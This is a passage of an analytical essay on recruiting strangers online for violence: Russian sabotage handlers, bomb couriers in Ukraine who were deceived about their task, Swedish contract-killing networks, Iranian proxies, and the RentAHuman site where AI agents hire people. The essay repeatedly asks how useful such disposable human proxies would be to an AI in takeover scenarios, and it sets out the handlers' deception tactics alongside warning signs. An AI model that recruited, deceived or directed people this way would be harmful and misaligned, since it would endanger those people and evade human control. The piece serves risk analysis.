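The arrangement continued despite the dispute over money. The handlers pointed Earl to a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, both owned by Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman and prominent critic of President Putin. Earl arranged for someone to film the premises and discussed kidnapping Chichvarkin. Reeves, who by now knew about Wagner, approached Mensah again.

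It isn't clear how many of these people meant what they said. Reeves claimed he was stringing Earl along to get paid for the first fire, and the judge accepted that this might have been one of his reasons. Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in Wales, agreed a price with Earl for attacking the wine shop, but later told police he had only wanted a refund for some bad cocaine. He was convicted anyway, but a handler in Russia reading Earl's messages would have had trouble telling a committed recruit from someone who only wanted his money back.

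Police arrested Earl on 10 April 2024, three weeks after the fire, and the other five between then and August. In October 2025 the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in custody and six more on licence (supervised release). Reeves received 13 years in total, and the three men who went to the warehouse received between eight and ten years each. Evans, who had no part in the fire, received seven years for failing to report what he knew and three more for drug dealing.

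ICCT lists Earl's group among its "believers", 26 people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance. But the judge thought Earl's pro-Russian remarks might have been role play, rejected his claim that the handlers had groomed him, and put his actions down mainly to "simple and ugly greed". She had read his messages and heard the trial, so her view is probably more reliable. Some of ICCT's other believers might also look less ideological if as much evidence about them were public.

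### Posing as a recruit

In July 2024, three months after Earl's arrest, Privet Bot was still recruiting. Journalists from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and four other news outlets wrote to the account under a false name. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes the conversation.

The journalists invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor and wanted extra money. They gave him a family, hobbies, a social media profile and a fake identity document, in case the recruiter questioned him closely. The recruiter asked about military experience and past crimes, but the conversation quickly moved to specific offers.

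Automated menus first asked for a language and a country, and then a real person appears to have taken over. Despite its name, the account was mostly not automated. After a brief exchange, the recruiter offered money for spying on military bases, burning NATO vehicles and committing murder. He wanted Ivanov to start with a practice exercise and send a video of it. He was disappointed that Ivanov worked alone, because a group could do more. This fits ICCT's finding about groups and suggests that at least one recruiter preferred them.

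When Ivanov asked for an address to attack, the recruiter told him to suggest his own targets. Al-Sudani had similarly let Lutchman choose the target. This saves the handler work but limits him to targets the recruit thinks of. Someone using the same account had recently insisted on approving Earl's next fire, so the recruiter may have wanted to see whether Ivanov had any ideas before spending more time on him.

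The journalists showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies in Germany, Estonia, Austria and Latvia. Four said it closely resembled cases they had seen. The Latvian agency didn't comment on the account but said Russian intelligence had used Telegram in "several instances". A source at one German agency called low-level agents "cheap, fast and safe" and said these agents often don't know whether they work for organised crime or a secret service.

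When OCCRP published the conversation, nobody had publicly connected Privet Bot to a particular attack. The London sentencing remarks did so a year later, which makes the conversation more valuable as evidence. But the journalists stopped before Ivanov had done anything, so they couldn't learn whether the recruiter would have paid him or asked him to do something else next.

It also doesn't show how many of the people who wrote to the account went on to commit a crime. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, told OCCRP that such recruiting has a very low success rate but also costs very little. One channel that advertised the account had about 550,000 subscribers. If one in 10,000 of them had written in and one in ten of those had carried out an attack, there would have been five or six attackers. These rates are invented, but they show how a recruiter with a big enough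 audience can find attackers while persuading very few of the people it reaches.

### When failure is good enough

RUSI argues that even unsuccessful attacks can serve Russia's purposes because they frighten people, use up police time and show Russia how European governments respond. Kinga Redlowska, one of the paper's authors, made the same argument in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026). Estonia's security service also told OCCRP that the amount of property burned is not a measure of an attack's success.

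Some attacks had effects out of proportion to the damage. In the summer of 2024, parcels exploded at DHL facilities in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham, and cargo companies and aviation authorities tightened their security. In November 2025, an explosion damaged a railway line in eastern Poland without derailing a train, and the Polish government deployed thousands of soldiers to protect infrastructure.

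But Poland also closed the last Russian consulate on its territory after the railway attack, so the attack had consequences for Russia too. And RUSI's argument is hard to test if a burned warehouse and a botched fire both count as successes for Russia. IISS instead judges the campaign by its apparent aim of reducing European support for Ukraine, and concludes that it has failed so far. Military aid hasn't fallen significantly, and European defence spending rose by around 12% in 2024 and again in 2025. Failed attacks clearly do some harm to European countries, but they don't necessarily get Russia what it wants.

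The operations have also often been exposed. Richard Moore, then the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in September 2024 that Russia was using criminals because it couldn't use its own people. He called them unreliable and not particularly professional, and said the authorities could usually catch them. Arrest rates vary by country. Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states, but only 69 for 210 incidents in Germany, France and Britain together. Part of the gap arises because drone, ship and cyber incidents haven't led to arrests. The arrests mostly remove people whom the handlers considered expendable. Six men went to prison over the London plots, and the judge remarked that no Russian national had been exposed to capture.

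The number of plots that authorities stop is harder to estimate. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that the first version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC dataset had 110 incidents, of which perpetrators carried out 89 and authorities foiled 21. That is a completion rate of 81% for known plots, compared with the 11% that Dass found for Islamic State plots directed online.

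The gap doesn't mean that Russian handlers are seven times as good, because spraying graffiti is much easier than killing people, and an attack that happens is more likely to become public than one that doesn't. The compilers expect the true number of foiled plots to be significantly higher, since intelligence services don't always disclose them. An attack can also count as carried out even if the handler is unhappy with the result, as Earl's handlers were.

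A handler who only wants disruption can manage with a success rate far below 81%. If he commissions 20 fires, each with a one-in-five chance of success, and doesn't mind which ones succeed, he can expect about four, and the chance of getting at least one is about 99%. But if his plan needs five people to all succeed, the same odds mean it works only about once in 3,000 tries. Even if each person is 80% reliable, the plan works only about a third of the time.

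These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. When police arrest one recruit, they may find messages that lead to the next. This hurts both kinds of handler, but failure is worse for the one with the precise plan, because a failed attempt on a particular person warns that person. A handler who wants to spread fear may welcome the alarm.

The plots against named individuals fit this pattern. The plan to kidnap Chichvarkin ended with Earl's arrest. In October 2025 French police arrested four Russian men on suspicion of plotting to kill the dissident Vladimir Osechkin, after they reportedly watched his home earlier that year. Two cases can't establish a rate, but the way Russia divides the work also fits the pattern. According to IISS, Russian officers still carry out the highly skilled operations against high-priority targets. The skill gap between proxies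 and officers may be narrowing, though, since IISS also sees growing numbers of semi-skilled proxies who use more complex methods.

How useful disposable agents would be to an AI system therefore depends on the task. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario needs one stranger to mix the vials correctly, and it could try many strangers as long as the failures attracted no attention. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need people who will keep servers running for years. A few warehouse arsons are weak evidence about whether people recruited this way could be that reliable.

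## Recruits in the Russia-Ukraine war who were deceived about their task

The largest known use of remote recruitment is in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where each side accuses the other of hiring its citizens online as saboteurs. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) says that Russian services drew 365 Ukrainian minors into sabotage and terrorism between 2024 and 2026, according to InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026), a reprint of Radio Svoboda's reporting. Minors made up 26.4% of all recruits, which implies a total of about 1,380, eight times the number of people in ICCT's dataset for the rest of Europe. In that dataset, about 6% were under 18.

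The share of minors was similar in earlier SSU figures. NikVesti's *Ukraine's Security Service detains 700 suspects in cooperation with Russia* reports that 175 of the 700 people detained since the spring of 2024 were minors. Later in 2025, the SSU put the total at more than 800, including 240 minors, some only 11 years old.

Ukrainian prosecutors count far fewer recruited minors than the SSU's 365. They have named 45 as suspects since February 2022, and courts have convicted 23 of them. Some of the 365 may have been under 14, the age of criminal liability, but that can't explain the whole gap. A prosecutor told the Institute for War & Peace Reporting (*Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage*) that the Kharkiv region alone had 24 child suspects in a single year. The agencies must be counting different things, and neither has published its criteria.

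On the Russian side, the best figures come from the human rights project Pervy Otdel and the research group Parubets Analytics. They found eight sabotage verdicts from 2012 to 2021 and 300 since February 2022, according to The Insider's *Number of sabotage convictions in Russia up more than 100-fold* (2026). The yearly count rose from 20 in 2023 to 78 in 2024 and 101 in 2025, and had reached 105 by the end of September 2026. Their data cover 423 convicted people. Of the 304 whose sentences are known, 222 received ten years or more.

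The only count for Russian minors is broader, covering terrorism charges as well as sabotage. The Moscow Times' *Over 150 Russian Teenagers Convicted of Terrorism or Sabotage Since Ukraine Invasion* (2025) reports at least 158 convictions, but the charges include incitement, which needn't involve a handler or a physical act.

### What the figures leave open

A sabotage conviction doesn't prove that anyone directed the saboteur online. A Russian who burns railway equipment because he opposes the war is counted the same way as a teenager paid by a stranger to do it. Outsiders can check little about these cases because the courts have classified the identities of most of the people convicted. A guilty verdict is also weak evidence of what someone did, since Pervy Otdel knows of only one sabotage case that ended with the charges dropped. The Insider's *Dissidents by chance* argues that the Kremlin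 has taken to labelling random people as traitors and terrorists. Blaming Ukrainian handlers also lets the government avoid admitting that some Russians attack their own railways by choice.

Ukraine has a similar incentive, because many Ukrainians resent the conscription service and arson against its vans looks less like a protest if Russia ordered it. Radio Svoboda's investigators concluded in 2024 that Russia wanted these fires to look like the work of an underground movement against mobilisation. An arsonist could both resent the service and be working for Russia, since a recruiter would sensibly start with people who already dislike the target. One 17-year-old, whom the BBC calls Vlad, said he had no sympathy for Russia but that "nobody likes conscription officers".

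The evidence that someone is recruiting saboteurs online is much stronger than the evidence about who is doing it. The BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* reports that journalists joined several Telegram channels under an alias and that accounts quickly offered them money for arson. The BBC could not verify that the Russian state was responsible. When it put allegations by Ukraine's security service (the SSU) to the Russian embassy in London, the embassy accused Ukraine of doing the same to Russians, including children.

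In October 2026 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced the convictions of 39 people aged 15 to 30 who, it said, had taken jobs from Ukrainian handlers on Telegram. Kommersant's *ФСБ* (2026) reports that the handlers then blocked them or paid them far less than promised. The men who burned the London warehouse made the same complaint about their handlers on the Russian side.

Ukraine also publishes some information about refusals, which is almost entirely missing from the records of other campaigns. By December 2026, 285 children and their parents had told police about attempts to recruit them, according to InternetUA's *Росія вербує українських підлітків для диверсій* (2026). Neither this figure nor the count of 365 recruits includes children who ignored the message, and there may be thousands of them, so the two figures can't be used to estimate the share of children who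 refuse.

Police figures allow a rough completion rate for the most serious attacks. According to Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026), handlers used Ukrainian recruits in nine terrorist attacks in 2024 and 61 in 2025. Police stopped 27 of the 61 during preparation, so 34 went ahead, or 56%. That is below the 81% for Russian operations in the rest of Europe but far above the 11% for the Islamic State's online plots, perhaps because in some of the Ukrainian attacks recruits only had to turn up with a bag.

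### Couriers who didn't know they were carrying bombs

On 14 February 2025 a 42-year-old woman walked up to a group of soldiers outside a café in Mykolaiv, in southern Ukraine. According to the SSU, a Russian handler had told her that her bag held money and promised her a quick payment for taking it to someone in the city. The bag held a bomb, which four teenagers aged 14 to 17 had made on Russian instructions. The handlers detonated it remotely as she reached the soldiers. The explosion killed her and three soldiers, and injured seven other people.

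She can't confirm what she believed, and the SSU has an incentive to portray Russian handlers as ruthless. But New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* reports that she had left her infant at a nearby hostel, which suggests she expected to come back.

Two weeks earlier, an unemployed 21-year-old man had walked into an army enlistment office in Rivne, in western Ukraine, with a bomb in his backpack. The explosion killed him and injured eight servicemen. NV's *Russia used and eliminated its own agent in Rivne bombing* reports the SSU's conclusion that he was an unwitting proxy and that his handlers killed him to get rid of a witness.

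A 15-year-old girl in Kharkiv survived a similar job. She told IWPR that she had turned down an offer to commit arson, and that the recruiter then asked her to help catch a policeman who took bribes. In December 2024 she set up a phone to film a police station and left a package in a bin outside, which she said she thought contained a listening device. It exploded, narrowly missing two police officers and two other people. Her word isn't conclusive, because anyone suspected of a bombing has a motive to plead ignorance. If she is telling the truth, the recruiter turned to deception within one conversation because she had refused an open request to commit a crime.

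Recruits who were deceived about their task are probably a minority. The SSU's spokesman said in 2025 that most recruits had acted knowingly, although some had been deceived. Some of those who died also knew they were taking part in an attack. On 11 March 2025, a bomb exploded while two boys were holding it near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk. It killed the 17-year-old, and his 15-year-old friend lost both legs. The SSU says they had built the bomb themselves and were on their way to plant it. However, they seem not to have known that the handler might detonate it while they were holding it.

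IWPR describes that explosion as premature, which is consistent with an accident. The SSU says it was deliberate and that a second bomb, which the boys had left in a rented flat, exploded at the same moment. If that is true, an accident is very unlikely. But the SSU belongs to one side in the war, and no court had ruled on the claim when the SSU made it.

Courts have ruled on two other attacks, although the public accounts of both verdicts come from the SSU. In the Kharkiv region, a woman was sentenced to 12 years in prison for making a bomb that a 15-year-old boy took by taxi to a National Guard unit. The SSU says that the handlers tracked the boy's phone and detonated the bomb as he handed it to a soldier, killing them both. It doesn't say what the boy thought he was carrying.

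The second verdict concerns an attack in Kamianets-Podilskyi on 5 February 2025, four days after the one in Rivne. According to the SSU, a 17-year-old student made the bomb and left it in a hiding place for another recruit, a man who was supposed to take it to an enlistment office. The man suspected that the handlers would kill him as a witness, so he sent the bomb as an ordinary parcel, and the delivery worker who brought it died. The court sentenced the man to life in prison and the student to 15 years.

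### Why the recruit's ignorance helped the handler

Couriers who don't know what they are carrying will do things they would otherwise refuse. Hardly anyone will knowingly carry a bomb that is about to explode, so the Islamic State had to find people who were willing to die, while the handlers in Mykolaiv only needed someone who would agree to deliver cash. The woman also had no reason to look nervous as she approached the soldiers, who seem to have paid her little attention.

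A courier who thinks she is carrying money also can't tell the police what the target is or who built the bomb. The courier in the Mykolaiv attack was dead and couldn't contradict Russian media when they claimed that she was a mother avenging her only son, who had supposedly died after being forced into the army.

But an unwitting proxy doesn't know there is a right moment to act, so the handler has to choose it from a distance and needs to know what is happening. In the Kharkiv region, the handler had the boy's location. In Rivne, according to New Lines Magazine, a handler watched a livestream from the recruit's phone. One recruit told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that he was on a video call with the organisers the whole time he was planting explosives, and that he didn't know the target was the police.

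Watching live largely lets handlers check the result, but they still couldn't see everything. In Kamianets-Podilskyi the recruit handed his job to a stranger, and the handlers either didn't notice or didn't mind. Vlad had instructions to livestream the van in which he planted a bomb, but the camera couldn't show his handler that the SSU, which foiled the attack, was also watching Vlad.

A handler who kills couriers avoids paying them but has more trouble recruiting others. The SSU now warns the public that anyone asked to "just bring a bag" to a police station or enlistment office is being set up to die. The man in Kamianets-Podilskyi had evidently realized on his own that he was meant to die.

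### Three kinds of deception

A handler can lie about who is giving the order, what the task is for, or how dangerous it is for the recruit. Handlers often combine these lies, but a recruit who sees through one may still believe another, and each lie leaves different warning signs.

In several Ukrainian cases, handlers lied about who was giving the orders. Ukrinform's *Russian agents arrested in Odesa, Lviv for sabotage operations* reports that two 19-year-olds in Lviv set fire to a post office and the entrances of residential buildings because they thought they were working for the SSU against criminals inside. In the Kyiv region, a handler posing as a Ukrainian law enforcement officer told teenagers that girls they had met online were under arrest for treason, and threatened to charge the teenagers as accomplices. According to Channel 24's *Российские спецслужбы, выдавая себя за СБУ, заставили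 подростков совершить диверсии*, a 17-year-old then burned several lorries to avoid being charged.

The obvious warning sign is that someone claiming to be a police officer is demanding that the recruit commit a crime. The recruit can also check the officer's identity by calling the agency on its published number, which an impostor doesn't control. The threat makes this less likely, because a frightened teenager who believes he is a suspect won't want to call the police.

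An impostor can also pose as a private individual. A 14-year-old girl in Rivne is awaiting trial for killing a soldier in January 2026. According to police, she thought she was helping a Russian man she had met on Telegram, but he was taking instructions from an FSB officer. InternetUA's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових. Як ФСБ вербує підлітків* (2026) adds that the handler also deceived the soldier by writing to him under her name. She could hardly have checked who was directing the man she knew, but the request itself was enough to warn her.

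When recruiters lie about a task's purpose, the task itself can look innocent, and the warning signs are in the details around it. A handler told one teenage girl that the bomb parts she was moving were "ordinary radio antennas", according to the SSU. But she had collected them from one hiding place and was taking them to another, and ordinary antennas wouldn't need to be hidden. In Kharkiv, the warning sign was that the recruiter who claimed to be fighting corruption had just offered the girl money for arson. In Mykolaiv, it was that someone would trust a stranger from the Internet with a bag of cash.

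These questions are much easier to ask afterwards. Splitting a task among several people also makes them harder, because each person sees only one detail. An 18-year-old in Kharkiv agreed to read out a false report of a break-in at a shop in Lviv, at the other end of the country. The SSU says the call drew police to a place where a bomb had been planted. She clearly knew the report was false, but she couldn't have worked out its purpose from that alone.

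Danger is the hardest of the three to judge, because recruits who have already agreed to plant a bomb expect some risk. They should worry that the handler controls the detonation, knows where they are and would be safer with them dead. Several recruits did notice the danger. Vlad told the BBC he thought he might die while connecting the bomb. A 15-year-old chemistry student in Kharkiv feared that the handlers would set off his bomb while he was holding it, and it exploded almost as soon as he put it down. Both went ahead anyway. Vlad had received about $100 of the $1,500 promised for an earlier fire, and his handler said he would get the rest after the bombing.

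### The Uber driver in Ohio

Fraudsters in the United States used an unwitting proxy without recruiting anyone. On 25 March 2024 they telephoned William Brock, an 81-year-old man in South Charleston, Ohio, and demanded $12,000 in supposed bond money for a relative. They then sent an Uber driver, 61-year-old Loletha Hall, to his house. According to ABC News' *What we know about the shooting of an Uber driver in Ohio*, Hall thought she was collecting a package for delivery. Brock took her for one of the criminals and shot her six times.

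In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of murder after less than two hours. Law&Crime reports that his claim of self-defence failed because Hall was unarmed and posed no threat.

The fraudsters had lied to Hall about the purpose of the trip. They probably didn't foresee her death, which gained them nothing, but they had sent her to meet a man they had just frightened. The warning signs a Ukrainian courier might have spotted were missing. Drivers collect packages for strangers every day, for normal fares, and the request came through a company Hall already worked with. Uber also performed most of a handler's tasks by finding someone nearby, passing on the job and arranging her pay. Hall had no way to know about the phone calls, and Uber banned the account that ordered the trip only after her death (Fortune, 2024).

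## Contract violence by teenagers recruited online in Sweden

Swedish gangs sell shootings and bombings, a business that Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls "violence as a service". A client orders an attack from a network, which finds someone to carry it out, often by advertising in online group chats. The person who takes the job is frequently a teenager who never meets the client.

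The best-known supplier is Foxtrot, a drug-smuggling network led by Rawa Majid, a Swedish-Iraqi man. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot*, Foxtrot dates from 2021, advertises on Snapchat, Telegram and Signal, and often uses very young people with whom it has no direct link. JNS's *Iran’s European proxies* (2026) reports that one of Foxtrot's chat groups had up to 11,000 members before it closed. Vaughan (2026), in *Norwegian teenager found guilty of flying to UK to carry out hit*, reports that Foxtrot targets children as young as 12.

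Gangs value younger children partly because, as of April 2026, Swedish prosecutors couldn't charge anyone under 15 (Blackburn, 2026, *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*). Prosecutors counted 102 murder-related cases with a suspect under 15 in the first eight months of 2024, up from 31 in the same months of 2023. But the gangs also use many teenagers who are old enough to go to prison, so the age limit can't be the only reason they recruit young people. Europol thinks that recruits without criminal records also appeal to gangs because the police aren't looking for them. Some teenagers also look for violent jobs themselves, as Dylan Earl did when he sought out the Wagner Group.

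### Who does what, and what each of them knows

Europol divides the work into four roles, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*. An instigator orders the attack and pays for it, usually from another country. A recruiter finds somebody to commit it, an enabler arranges the weapons, transport and contacts, and a perpetrator carries it out. The recruiter is a broker, but enablers are harder to classify because some are themselves hired in a group chat for one task, such as watching an address.

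Perpetrators often know very little about the victim or the location of the attack. This makes an attack quicker to set up, because nobody has to spend weeks preparing the recruit, but Europol warns that it makes recruits more likely to hurt the wrong people. Bombs can also hurt people other than the intended victim, and one in a stairwell endangers everyone who lives in the building. The Swedish Courts' *Mål om sprängdåd i Hässelby, Linköping och Fullerö* summarises a trial over three bombings within four days in September 2023. Two bombs went off in the stairwells of apartment buildings and the third on a driveway between two houses, where it killed a young woman.

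The division of labour protects the people at the top, because a perpetrator who has only dealt with a nickname can't tell the police who paid for the attack. His messages can still be evidence, though. A 2026 Supreme Court filing by the Swedish Prosecution Authority concerns a man who had told a shooter by chat where to go, how to get there and how he would receive further instructions. The man said they had been discussing a phone for drug dealing. But the shooter had written to someone else that evening that he had got a phone and was on his way to fetch a gun. The district court compared the timing of the messages and concluded that the instructions were for the attempted murder.

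Teenagers sometimes give the orders as well as carry them out. In a case summarised by the Swedish Courts (2024), a boy was convicted of instigating three murders and seven attempted murders. Instigation in Swedish law means inducing someone to commit a crime, so Europol might call him a recruiter. Free Malaysia Today's *3 teens convicted over shooting attack on Israeli defence firm* (2025) describes a teenager who persuaded an underage shooter to open fire.

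### Johannes Natland's trip to Huddersfield

In July 2026 a London jury convicted Johannes Natland, a 19-year-old Norwegian, of conspiring to commit a murder for Foxtrot. Prosecutors and court reporters have described almost every step of the plot, but not who ordered it or who the intended victim was.

Natland came from a middle-class family in Stavanger, played football and wanted to be a lawyer. He had started experimenting with drugs at 13 and had spent time in a psychiatric centre, where he met another teenager. In March 2025 that teenager messaged him about a killing that paid €25,000. Minutes later Natland was in a group chat with Generalen, a 17-year-old recruiter from his own town, and an English-speaking boss who called himself Agent 47. Just over an hour after that, he wrote to his girlfriend that he was going on a "crazy mission".

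Foxtrot advertises to thousands of strangers, but this offer came from an acquaintance. The network didn't know Natland and was linked to the acquaintance through another person. The crew that burned the London warehouse came together in much the same way.

Agent 47 directed the journey closely. When Natland landed in Manchester on 17 March, border officers stopped him and released him on bail to return for the next direct flight home. Instead, he took a taxi to Huddersfield, where a fixer led him to two guns, ammunition and £2,000 in cash. He also had the use of a stolen car. The Islamic State's planners could rarely offer such support. Munir Abdulkader, for example, had to buy his own rifle, and the sale went through an FBI source.

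Police arrested Natland in his hotel room early on 19 March, hours before the planned killing. He didn't yet know the target, because Foxtrot tells its recruits whom to kill only at the last moment. He was a witting proxy, since he knew he was there to kill somebody, but he couldn't have warned the victim or told the police whom to protect. Investigators have never identified the intended victim.

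According to JNS, the police had two leads. Norwegian officers had intercepted a message from Generalen about a "mission in Europe", and Natland, who was 18, had told friends at a party that he was going to get a lot of money and that someone would die. A teacher and a classmate reported him. Foxtrot's precautions kept its boss and its client hidden but did not prevent Natland from boasting to his friends.

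On 17 March, the day Natland flew out, Norwegian police had also arrested Generalen over another plot, but this didn't stop the operation. Arresting a recruiter after he has introduced the recruit to the boss may be too late, because he has already done most of his job.

At his trial, Natland said he had never meant to kill anyone. He told the jury he had planned to shoot himself in the foot and feared that Foxtrot would kill him if he backed out. It took a retrial and more than 17 hours of deliberation to convict him. The judge said she was sure he would have gone through with the killing if the police hadn't intervened. She pointed to the excitement in his messages, and her view seems better supported than his. The Jewish Chronicle's *Teen hitman from Norway hired by Iran-backed gang that ‘targets Jews’* (2026) reports that she sentenced him to 20 years in October 2026.

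Generalen was sentenced to 14 years in Norway, where a 16-year-old is awaiting trial. British police arrested three men and released them on bail or under investigation. JNS, citing the Daily Mail, names a man as Agent 47 and says he was arrested in Iraq in December, but The Jewish Chronicle's later report from the sentencing says Agent 47's identity and whereabouts remain unknown. Only two people, both teenagers, are known to have been convicted over the plot.

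### Europol's task force

Europol launched a task force called GRIMM on 29 April 2025 to target the whole chain, including the people who give the orders. Sweden leads it. The other founding members were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Norwegian Police's *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025). Iceland, Spain and the United Kingdom have since joined.

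Riehle (2025), in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, notes that the plan included cooperation with technology companies from the start. Within a year, police had met Google, Meta, TikTok and Snapchat to discuss how to curb recruitment. Theodor Smedius, a Swedish police superintendent, welcomed this but said that some platforms, which he didn't name, "still won't come to the table". The four companies that Blackburn lists don't include Telegram or Signal, two of the three apps on which British prosecutors say Foxtrot advertises.

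GRIMM made 193 arrests in its first six months, and TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* gives the breakdown by role:

| Role | Arrests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 84 | 44% |
| Perpetrators | 63 | 33% |
| Enablers | 40 | 21% |
| Instigators | 6 | 3% |

Two-thirds of those arrested were therefore suspected of something other than carrying out the violence. That is a better result than in the London arson case, where nobody above Earl was caught. But few were suspected of ordering attacks, and the table doesn't show how many were teenagers. Generalen, who would count as a recruiter, was 17.

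The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026) reports a total of 280 arrests by the end of the first year, including six "High Value Targets". Investigators had also identified 1,417 people and more than 14,000 accounts connected to the trade, or about ten accounts per person, though some accounts may belong to people not yet identified.

In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five more suspected organisers and recruiters, none older than 31 (Albanian Daily News, *Ordering Violence from Abroad*, 2026). One, a 21-year-old Swede arrested in Tangier, allegedly held a leading role in Foxtrot. Another 21-year-old Swede, arrested in Spain, is suspected of involvement in about 20 serious violent crimes. He allegedly gave recruits weapons and taught them how to use them. If so, this market can also make up for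 some of the inexperience that spoiled so many of the Islamic State's online plots.

Arresting organisers should disrupt a network more than arresting perpetrators. The network can quickly recruit another shooter from a group chat with thousands of members, while a broker's contacts and supply of weapons take longer to rebuild. But if a 17-year-old can recruit for murders in several countries, some brokers can't be very hard to replace either.

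It isn't clear that GRIMM has reduced the violence. Sweden recorded 92 cases of lethal violence in 2024, down from 121 in 2023, according to its National Council for Crime Prevention, but that fall came before the task force existed, so GRIMM can't have caused it. Arrest totals are hard to interpret because they may rise when the police get better or when there are more crimes to solve. As late as June 2026, Europol said that criminals were recruiting children on an "industrial scale", and a senior European law enforcement official told ABC News, in *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026), that the practice was "spreading like wildfire".

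### Iran as a customer

Governments can also hire attackers through this market. Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions on Foxtrot. Britain said it did so because the network had taken part in attacks on Jews and Israelis across Europe for Iran's government, according to the Associated Press' *Norwegian teenager convicted for his role in murder-for-hire* (2026).

For a state, the main benefit of using a gang is that it already has recruiters, weapons and willing teenagers. An Iranian officer would need only one contact in the network, whereas Russia's handlers have had to find many of their saboteurs themselves. An AI handler could benefit in the same way, but it would need the enablers more than the recruiters, because it could write recruiting messages itself but couldn't hide a gun for someone to collect.

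The clearest example of an attack on an Israeli target took place in Copenhagen on 2 October 2024, when two Swedes, then aged 16 and 18, threw grenades at the Israeli embassy and damaged the terrace of a neighbouring house. In February 2026 a Danish court convicted them of terrorism and sentenced them to 12 and 14 years in prison. The court ruled that they had acted by agreement with unidentified accomplices in a Swedish criminal network, according to The Local's *Two Swedes jailed in Denmark for attack on Israeli embassy* (2026). The younger man admitted belonging to Foxtrot, which had recruited him while he was at secondary school. Both men's lawyers said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

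The Danish prosecutor said the network had acted as the armed wing of "a Middle Eastern terrorist organization", according to The New Arab's *Two Swedes jailed in Denmark for attack on Israeli embassy*. This does not prove that Iran ordered the attack. A political client is likely, since a drug gang gains little from attacking an embassy, but the accomplices who could name the client have not been identified.

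Foxtrot also has its own feuds and drug business, so its link to Iran is weak evidence of who ordered any particular job. The head of counter-terrorism policing in London said her officers had found no evidence of a direct link to Iran in Natland's case, although many headlines about him called Foxtrot an Iran-backed gang. Natland probably did not know who the client was, and nothing suggests that he cared.

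### Iran's direct recruitment of Israelis

Iran has also recruited people inside Israel over the Internet, without going through a gang. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, said it uncovered 13 serious cases of spying for Iran in 2024 and that prosecutors charged 27 Israelis in them. Not all of the 27 were recruited online. The cases averaged about two people each, so these recruits also often worked with others.

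The tasks tend to start small, as they do in Russian operations. In October 2024 the Shin Bet and the Israeli police said a handler had recruited a 30-year-old man from Ramat Gan, near Tel Aviv, after contacting him through social media. They said he began with jobs such as spraying graffiti and went on to burn cars. He then allegedly agreed to kill an Israeli and to throw a grenade at a house, and tried to obtain weapons, but was arrested before he could carry out either attack.

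Natland's first offer, by contrast, was for a murder. Foxtrot could skip the small jobs partly because an acquaintance had put Natland forward and a fixer was waiting with the guns. The man in Ramat Gan had to look for weapons himself, and his handler had only the earlier jobs to judge him by. Going through a gang saves a handler time, but it also means more people could inform on the plot. An arrested Foxtrot recruiter may have messages about several plots on his phone, whereas one of Iran's online recruits can expose himself and whoever he brings in.

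## RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people

Foxtrot's group chats are a market for violence. RentAHuman is a public website for hiring strangers to run errands, and its founders built it so that AI agents could do the hiring. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. (Krook credits someone else and dates the site to 2025, but the press coverage agrees on Liteplo and Tani.)

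### How an agent hires someone

A developer can connect an AI agent to the site through an API, which lets any program send the site requests, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools. People can also use the site through a browser.

According to RentAHuman's documentation for its MCP channel, which Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces as of May 2026, a connected agent can search profiles by skill and hourly rate and write to a particular person. It can also post a "bounty", a public listing with a description, a price and room for up to 500 people. People apply, and the agent accepts or rejects them.

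The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photo with a time or location attached. The site holds the hirer's money in escrow until the hirer approves the work. An agent can instead open a dispute, which freezes the money until the site's staff decide.

The site therefore helps with all five of a handler's stages, from finding a person to paying them. Checking the result is still the weakest stage. A time-stamped photo of a parcel on a doorstep is better evidence than a stranger's word, but it doesn't show what is in the parcel or who else has handled it.

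An agent can register with only a name and an e-mail address, and needs no human operator. To pay, a standard account gets a link to a checkout page, where the operator is expected to make the payment, according to the documentation. This is a weak guarantee that a person has approved the job, since some agents can use payment cards, and Becher describes agents paying from their own digital wallets. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes, however, that most agents on the site work for a company or for the developer who connected them.

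### Many profiles, few finished jobs

RentAHuman reported about 539,000 profiles in February 2026 and more than 776,000 by July. In early December it advertised more than 787,000, so growth had almost stopped. A profile is free and shows only that somebody once signed up. JURIST's commentator signed up "mostly out of curiosity".

The home page doesn't give the number of finished jobs. In March, Tani told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500, or less than one for every hundred profiles. Even that number is hard to reconcile with the public listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a study by the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, covers 303 listings public on 20 February, and hirers had filled at most about 300 places in them. Either business grew almost twentyfold in three weeks, or Tani's number includes direct bookings and listings no longer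 public.

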